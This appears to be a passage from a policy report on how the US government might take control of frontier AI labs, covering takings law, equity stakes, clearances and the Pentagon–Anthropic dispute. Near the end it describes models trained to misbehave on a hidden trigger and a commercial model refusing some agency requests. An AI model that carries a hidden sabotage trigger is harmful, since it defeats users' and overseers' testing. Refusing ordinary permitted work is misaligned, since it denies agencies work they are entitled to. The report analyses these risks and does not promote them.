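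If officials took only a copy of the weights, the lab would keep the original and could go on selling access. Its loss might be small if the copy stayed on a classified network, and enormous if the government passed it to a competitor. A court setting compensation would have no market price to go by. It could use what the model cost to train, but that would leave out the failed experiments behind it. It could also estimate a licence fee, but no lab has sold an unrestricted licence to its best model.

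Trade secrets are property too. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government can owe compensation for disclosing a company's secret data after promising to keep it confidential. xAI is already testing how far this protection goes. It sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, as Musser (2026) recounts in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Musser argues that rules forcing labs to reveal trade secrets to the public could violate the Constitution. A secret handover to officials would do less damage because the methods would stay hidden from rivals.

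A temporary seizure can also cost the government more than rent. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court considered a laundry that the Army had taken over during World War II. It held that the government had to pay for the damage to the laundry's customer base as well as for the use of the plant. A lab whose commercial customers left during a year of federal control would have a similar but much larger claim.

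### What the bill might be

A lab's price depends heavily on when it is valued. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and jhallard put the labs' valuations early that year at about 25 times revenue. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That would have made the company worth about $1.2 trillion at 25 times revenue, or about $470 billion at 10 times. The higher figure is only illustrative, because investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows, but these figures show how much the owners could gain or lose from a court's choice of valuation method and date.

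OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. Adding the higher estimate for Anthropic brings the two labs' total to about $2 trillion. To buy Google DeepMind, the government would have to separate it from Google or buy control of the parent company, which is worth trillions.

The federal government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025 and borrowed about $1.8 trillion of that. Buying the two labs would cost more than a quarter of the year's spending and would roughly double the year's borrowing. At 4 percent interest, the added debt would cost about $80 billion a year. The country could afford this, and it would own two valuable companies in return. Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in a single pandemic relief law in 2020. But no president could pay for the purchase out of the DPA's fund, which can carry over only $750 million each year, less than one two-thousandth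 of the price.

The government would also have to pay for the labs' growth. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026 and reports that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

A threat of seizure could lower the price of buying a lab. In jhallard's scenario, investors worry that the government will requisition a lab's technology. Before the government has seized anything, the lab's valuation falls and it struggles to pay for compute it has already ordered. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the taking itself, so the government might not get the discount in a formal seizure, but it could get one by waiting until the lab needed help. In the scenario, the government guarantees the lab's debts and demands board seats in return.

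The Schneier on Security proposal to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic also depends on the companies first failing in the financial markets. The government did something similar in 2008, when it put the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under federal control. In exchange for financial support, it took the right to buy 79.9 percent of their common stock for almost nothing. A failing lab would be cheap to buy, but it might no longer be far ahead of its competitors.

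### The options in The Atlantic's report

The most widely repeated account of what Washington might do is *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, an article by Wong and Shroff that The Atlantic published in April 2026. Other sites have summarized it as a list of options the administration was exploring, which overstates what it found. Wong and Shroff drew on about a dozen conversations with former Pentagon and Trump administration officials, policy experts and legal scholars, so their article is better evidence of what informed people thought possible than of any official plan. However, one person told them that talk of the DPA within the administration had increased after Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

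Under the most extreme option, top researchers would work in secure government facilities, and the military would control centralized computing capacity. The article concluded that this was "in all likelihood not going to happen", partly because of the compensation the government would owe. Claw Times's summary of the article describes milder options. Officials could regulate labs like electricity companies, limiting their prices and requiring them to serve all customers. They could also take shares, fill board seats and place their own people inside the labs. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told The Atlantic that some kind of nationalization might become imperative if AI displaced much of the workforce and a handful of companies ran most of the economy.

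### Owning part of a lab

The administration had already begun buying stakes in private companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which was grant money the government had already promised the company. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By June 2026 it held stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites. Some of these stakes were golden shares.

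Sam Altman had been privately pitching officials on a government stake in AI companies for months, and in April 2026 OpenAI outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a version in which OpenAI would donate shares to the fund.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a far larger plan on June 2. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. The public fund would receive dividends, votes and seats on the companies' boards. Three days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of making the public partners "a beautiful thing". He did not specify a percentage, price or voting rights.

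| Stake | Size | Votes and other rights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10 percent | Votes with the board on most matters, no board seat | In place since August 2025 |
| Trump's remarks | Not stated | Not stated | No published terms |
| OpenAI's wealth fund idea | 5 percent of each leading company, as reported in July | Not stated | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | 50 percent | Votes, board seats and dividends | Proposed |

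The Sanders bill would avoid the $2 trillion price by paying nothing, which its opponents say makes it unconstitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that the bill is an uncompensated taking whatever Sanders calls it, and that the same method would let the government take a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land. Supporters could answer that taxes are not normally takings and that Congress may choose how companies pay them. That argument is strong for an ordinary tax but weaker for one whose stated purpose is to gain control of the companies. The tax might also fail because the Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and a tax on owning shares might count as one.

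A voluntary gift of shares raises no such problem. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that Sanders could also avoid the takings rule if the government pressured companies into giving up control instead of confiscating it. A lab that depends on the government for contracts, export licences and grid connections might find such a request hard to refuse, and a court would struggle to tell a gift from a forced payment.

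Talks seem to have slowed after the summer. Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* that Trump was still exploring stakes on June 22, and Moon reported Altman's 5 percent proposal on July 2. By early December, no lab had publicly agreed to terms.

The administration remained interested in owning shares. On October 6 Trump said that taxpayers would receive 40 percent of a new shipyard that the defense company Anduril is building in Maryland. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, found no published terms and could not tell whether the stake came with any say in the business. The stake is in a new subsidiary, not in Anduril itself. A government could use the same structure with an AI company, for example by taking a stake in a unit that builds military models but not in the rest of the lab.

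Buying a large stake in OpenAI or Anthropic might not give the government control of the company. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation that owns about a quarter of the company appoints its board. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic has the right to choose most of that company's directors. A government that bought half the ordinary shares of either company would still have to change these arrangements, by agreement or by law, before it could decide what the lab built.

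## How would secrecy rules and security clearances change a lab?

A government that owns no part of a lab can decide who works on its models and what those people may tell anyone else. It would do this with the secrecy rules that already bind defense contractors. If those rules covered a lab's core research, perhaps a third of its leading researchers could not take part, and most of the others would wait months for permission. But current law does not let the government classify a private lab's research just because it is important, so officials would need the lab's agreement, usually in a contract, or a new act of Congress.

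### How clearances work

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. Investigators check the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct, and an official then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The main levels are Secret and Top Secret, and normally only US citizens can hold either. Holders may see only what their work requires.

The most sensitive programmes also have compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list might not even know that the programme exists. A lab could put its training methods in one compartment and its model weights in another, so that few engineers could steal both, but researchers in different compartments could no longer discuss their work freely.

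The company needs its own facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for a particular piece of work, so it cannot apply on its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, then vets the senior managers and examines foreign ownership, control or influence. Companies must report any foreign holding of 5 percent or more. A small stake with no board seat may require only a formal promise from the board, while a controlling stake can mean handing the classified business to independent American directors. These rules matter to labs with foreign investors, such as OpenAI, which is partly owned by Japan's SoftBank, and Anthropic, whose investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. Google DeepMind has an American owner, but its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, where the researchers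 would need British vetting and an agreement between the British and American governments.

The government can also revoke a clearance, and an agency can suspend access before the case is decided. The employee can usually see the reasons and appeal within the executive branch. But the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have rarely reviewed the merits of these decisions since. Presidents can revoke clearances too, as Trump did to several political opponents in 2025. A lab that ran its main research under clearances would therefore need officials' continuing approval for its staff.

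### How long a clearance takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, published DCSA's 2026 averages for employees of private companies:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Other official figures are much lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 40 days for a Secret-level investigation and 60 for Top Secret, but these figures exclude the decision stage and the slowest tenth of cases. The longer averages are a better guide for a lab, because staff who have lived abroad or have family there tend to take longer to vet. Even those averages may be unreliable. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, federal auditors found in December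 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

DCSA's backlog of pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. But 5,000 lab employees would add only about 3 percent to the backlog, so officials could process them first if they wanted to.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers start before their vetting ends, after a preliminary decision based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. That estimate comes from incomplete data and includes jobs with no access to secrets. Workers can also get interim clearances, but these don't normally give access to the most sensitive compartments.

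Vetting continues after approval through automated checks for problems such as arrests and debts. Company representatives complained to DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop a trusted employee from moving to a new programme, and that there is no deadline for resolving alerts.

### What the labs already have

Frontier labs already do classified work, though it is mostly a peripheral part of their business. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that handle classified material. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon provided for cleared OpenAI engineers to support the military's use of the company's models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test what information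 Claude can give about them.

Work of this kind needs a small cleared team, while the rest of the company trains models in ordinary offices. President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews also sets up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do, which may require more cleared staff. The law firm Skadden's briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to prepare anyway.

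### Could officials classify private AI research?

The executive order that governs ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has someone produce for it, so it doesn't cover a training method that a lab develops with its own money. Once the lab signs a contract to develop a model for the Pentagon, officials can classify the resulting work. Two older laws cover more private research than the order does.

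The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secret all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless officials decided to release it. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors, but kept this category, called Restricted Data. Lawyers describe such data as "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would hold Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down.

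The government has used this law against people outside its own programme. When the company KMS Industries began research on laser fusion around 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission treated the research as Restricted Data and let the company continue only under an agreement that included security rules. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so the Supreme Court never decided whether "born secret" is compatible with free speech.

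As written, the act does not cover methods for training AI, which have nothing to do with nuclear material, but it could cover some of a model's output. If a model produced a usable warhead design, that design would probably be Restricted Data even though no person had leaked anything. A prosecutor might then argue that the weights contain the design, but a court would have to read the word "data" very broadly to make a whole general-purpose model secret for that reason.

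Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defense agencies any patent application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that publication would do so, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. About 6,000 orders are in force. The penalty for disobeying one is up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation for the damage the order causes.

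This law applies to inventions of any kind, so it could cover an AI method. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, then lifted it after he and the university protested. But a lab can avoid the law by not applying for a patent. Even if the government did impose an order, it would only keep the method from others, which the lab already wants to do.

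Congress could pass a "born secret" law for AI, but it would have to define the secret category without covering the techniques that universities teach and ordinary companies use. This was easier in 1946 because most of the relevant knowledge came from one government project. Much of modern AI comes from public papers, and a law against discussing new training methods would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

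### A research team moves behind the fence

Suppose a lab signs a contract to build the government's next model, and 100 researchers who develop its training methods come under clearance rules. The contract includes a guide to what is secret, such as the training recipe, the weights and the results of weapons tests. Citizens in the group apply for clearances and wait for a decision. Non-citizens lose access to the new work and move to work on the lab's commercial models, if those are different enough to keep separate.

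The cleared researchers work in an approved room with alarms and controlled entry, and may not bring in phones or personal laptops. Their computers are not connected to the public internet, so they can no longer check a training run from home.

On an isolated network, using outside code would become a daily nuisance because security staff must inspect each library before copying it in, and again with each update. Harris and Harris found that frontier researchers rely heavily on open-source software that attackers can tamper with, and IFP, a think tank, writes that some labs have codebases of up to billions of lines. The group would also need its own copy of the lab's AI coding models. Insiders told Harris and Harris that by early 2025 AI was already writing up to half of their lab's code.

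The group could use only cloud services that the government had approved for classified work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run such services, but the government's classified sites have far fewer chips than a frontier training cluster. The lab would have to wait for a new cleared data centre or train the model at an ordinary site with weaker protection.

Researchers would have to submit papers and talks on related work for government review before presenting or publishing them, even after leaving the lab. Papers they had already published would stay public. Researchers can now join a rival lab and use what they know there, but after conversion, passing on a classified method could be a crime.

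### How many researchers would lose access?

Labs do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so estimates have to rely on research about the wider field. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. A senior lab researcher similarly told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were born abroad.

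Many of these people have since become US citizens and can apply for clearances. If half of them have, 35 of the group's 100 researchers would be shut out. The number would be about 18 if three-quarters have become citizens, and about 53 if a quarter have. These numbers include permanent residents, who can otherwise work in the United States indefinitely.

Visa figures only partly show how many of a lab's staff are foreign nationals. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*, reports that the government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic over six fiscal years. That count leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, and it may include people who have since left.

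Clearance rules would affect researchers from China most. A Paulson Institute study, cited by the business news site KrASIA, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If half of those graduates are now US citizens, a group of 100 such researchers would include 19 Chinese nationals who could not get clearances and another 19 whose family ties would probably slow theirs.

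Most researchers of Chinese origin at American AI labs have built their careers in the US. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading ones who worked at US institutions in 2019. Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan told The Star (*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025) that such people tend to stay "despite all the tensions and obstacles". They would have more reason to leave if security rules stopped a lab from giving them its best work. In 2025 nearly 70 percent of researchers with first degrees from China were working in China, more than double the 2019 share, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

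The Limited Access Authorization is an existing exception for non-citizens with rare skills, and Harris and Harris want to expand it aggressively. It currently goes no higher than Secret and covers only information the government is willing to release to the person's home country, so it is useful for British researchers but nearly useless for Chinese ones.

Export rules can shut out foreign staff even without a clearance system. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's two most advanced models extended to the company's non-citizen employees. Commerce lifted the order on June 30, but only for those two models.

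Just Security recommends a graded system instead, modelled on the plans that chipmakers and aerospace firms use for controlled technology. Most employees would get basic checks of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts abroad. Only the few who could copy weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something like a full clearance investigation. Under this system, Chinese nationals could keep working on most models but might have to stay out of some weapons tests, because arms-export policy is to refuse them licences.

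The proposal relies partly on government help. A California law gives job applicants the right to see reports that outside investigators write about them, which discourages companies from ordering counterintelligence checks. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to offer labs help with vetting, so the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation. This would protect intelligence sources, but it would also let officials influence a private company's staffing without showing the employee the evidence. Anthropic raised a related concern in October 2026, when it told investors that its views on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

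### The case for tighter security

Supporters of stricter rules believe that foreign spies are already inside the labs. Harris and Harris conclude from their interviews that China has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab. Researchers told them that one good algorithmic idea can make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. Protecting the weights alone would not stop such an idea from leaking. A former OpenAI researcher also told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights. He said that managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months.

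This testimony, again mostly anonymous, dates from before April 2025, and Harris and Harris say most labs had improved somewhat by then. They advise assuming that China knows every American algorithmic secret, which is a cautious planning rule, not a finding. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a think tank's security plan, puts China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. China could know all the methods and still trail because it has fewer chips, so the gap doesn't show how many of the secrets it knows.

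The public evidence that insiders can be a threat is firmer. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese companies. *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on October 9, 2026, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, a ban on personal electronics and regular sweeps of the room would have been more useful than a background check. A security clearance did not stop Edward Snowden from taking secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013.

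Labs also have weak incentives to improve security on their own. Another former OpenAI researcher guessed that its leaders understood the risk but thought strong security would make them lose the race. A rule binding every American lab would remove much of that disadvantage. A War on the Rocks article (2025) argued that labs resemble private nuclear facilities and that companies cannot be expected to defend themselves against a determined state. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

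The government could start helping labs with security without clearing all their staff. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that intelligence agencies should put more resources into protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Harris and Harris want agencies to send labs regular threat warnings and quickly declassify useful information. IAPS would have the NSA offer labs voluntary help in detecting attacks, and test highly secure computing on a small scale to learn what it costs. These steps would require far fewer cleared staff and only slightly reduce the labs' independence.

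### The costs in speed and openness

A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, roughly as long as IAPS estimates the American lead over China to be. A lab that stopped work until its whole research group had clearances could lose that lead before it started again. Clearing researchers in stages would avoid the worst of the delay. Automation would also help by reducing the number of researchers the lab needs, and so the number to vet.

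Some of the delay would be permanent, because isolated networks, code inspections and compartments slow every experiment a little. Harris and Harris accept that too much security could be as damaging as too little, and propose that companies build tools, with government support, to make secure research less awkward. RAND, a research organization that studied security rules in seven US industries, warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. OpenAI or Google could afford a secure campus more easily than a start-up could, so heavy rules would tend to protect the companies already ahead.

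Secrecy would also make a lab harder to check from outside. Independent researchers could not repeat a classified safety test, and an employee who thought a model was dangerous could lawfully tell fewer people. The public may not know the rules. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear who was allowed to see it.

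## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance and a model built for national security work when it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The administration threatened to compel the company, then tried to shut it out of government and defense work, but Anthropic kept its limits. Two courts have since disagreed about the punishment, and the government has not gained any of the lab's weights or methods through the dispute.

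### From praise to a ban

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

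These limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once it was running on military systems. In the Cairo Review's terms, the Pentagon already had custody and access, and the two sides were disputing who had the final right to decide.

In late 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

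Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms by email for three months. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He still gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from some or all defense work. He might instead use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the limits.

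Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

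Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was the most dangerous of these measures for Anthropic. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the revenue implied by Anthropic's February valuation. But the company depended on chips and data centres from Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from much of its compute.

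### The deals other labs made

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. xAI had accepted an all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days earlier. OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, because it referred to existing laws and let OpenAI run its own safety software. In early March, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

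In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but the two approaches did differ. Anthropic's terms could forbid legal uses, while OpenAI's original terms relied mostly on existing legal limits and so offered less protection if the law was out of date.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the list of supporters in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

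### Should a supplier have a say in lawful military use?

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters choose the president and the Congress that writes the laws on surveillance and war, while a lab's executives answer to its directors and investors. If those executives can forbid a lawful operation, they are making defense policy without having been elected. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either forbidden use, so they saw themselves as defending a principle.

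They also had practical worries. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception, which might be impossible with a missile minutes away. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. And because a model is harder to inspect than most equipment, its buyer has to trust the maker more.

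Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision and that surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind. For example, agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers, and a capable model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. The company also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

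The complaint about a veto applies more to the surveillance limit than to the weapons limit. The weapons limit is largely a manufacturer's judgement about what its product can safely do, like the top speed an aircraft maker sets, and the case for it should weaken as models improve. The surveillance limit is partly a judgement about what the law ought to say, so it is much closer to the private policymaking the Pentagon objected to, though many people may be glad that a company drew that line.

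Even so, the Pentagon's argument is a better reason to buy from someone else than to punish Anthropic. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. In her earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she called the disagreement over who decides what AI is safe to do "an important public debate".

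### Two designations under two laws

According to Lawfare, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on March 3, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. One of the laws was section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains had left military networks open to tampering. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system to spy on it or disrupt it.

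The secretary can then exclude the supplier from such systems, including those used for intelligence, command and weapons. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and then tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The law does not let him ban a company from other agencies, or stop defense contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

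Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against nearly all of them in August. She held that section 3252 is about covert acts, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term is not committing sabotage. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It did not discuss alternatives in its letters to Congress. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the assessment instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

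She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded his powers.

The second designation used a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to designations under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The law's definition of risk is broader, covering the possibility that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product's design. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges gave less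 weight to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by 2 votes to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The ruling meant the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

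Critics think the decision stretches the law too far. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

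On October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending in late November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

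Going into December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defense contractors.

### Could Claude be both a risk and indispensable?

Hegseth's two threats of February 24 were hard to reconcile. Using the DPA would have required him to treat Claude as essential to national security, while designating Anthropic a supply chain risk required him to treat the company as a danger. Even after choosing the designation, he ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The war with Iran began the day after the ban, and the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that the military relied heavily on Claude to choose targets there.

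The two positions can be reconciled. The more an army depends on a supplier, the more damage that supplier could do, so the army could sensibly keep using Claude in a war while looking for a replacement. Government lawyers eventually settled on a version of this argument. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Once it was clear that the company had no access to models already in use, the government argued instead that Anthropic could secretly corrupt the next version before delivering it.

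That is technically possible. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models to misbehave only when given a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but a test can miss a trigger that the testers don't know about. A milder problem had already occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude and it refused some requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice, but the episode shows that a maker's training choices can interfere with an agency's work.

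However, any lab could hide a trigger in its model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The case for singling out Anthropic therefore depended on distrust, and the Pentagon's behavior undermined that case. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". A contract would not have removed the danger he had described, since government lawyers told the court that they feared secret changes regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. The email makes much more sense if the designation was a negotiating tactic.

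The D.C. Circuit's majority still found the fear reasonable, and judges usually defer to the military on such questions, especially in wartime. Its decision establishes that the Pentagon may act on such a suspicion under the 2018 law, but not that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything.

### What the pressure achieved

| Measure | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DPA order to supply Claude without limits | Threatened, then apparently dropped within days |
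| Ban at all federal agencies | Blocked in March, ruled unlawful in August |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under section 3252 | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Upheld in September, rehearing request pending |

The threats did not change Anthropic's position on the two uses, but they cost it some business. More than 100 corporate customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its Pentagon-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin answered that her March order had prevented most of the harm. The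 case therefore doesn't show whether the company could have held out without a court's protection.

A designation can also harm a company beyond what the law behind it authorizes. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with a small Claude subscription and a large Pentagon contract might well decide that keeping the two separate isn't worth the trouble.

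The effect on rival labs is harder to judge. The Pentagon got its lawful-use terms from OpenAI and xAI, but xAI had agreed before the ban, and Hegseth said in February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The larger effect may come in later negotiations. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's warning that others could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. A smaller lab, with less revenue from other customers and less money for lawyers, would find it harder to refuse.

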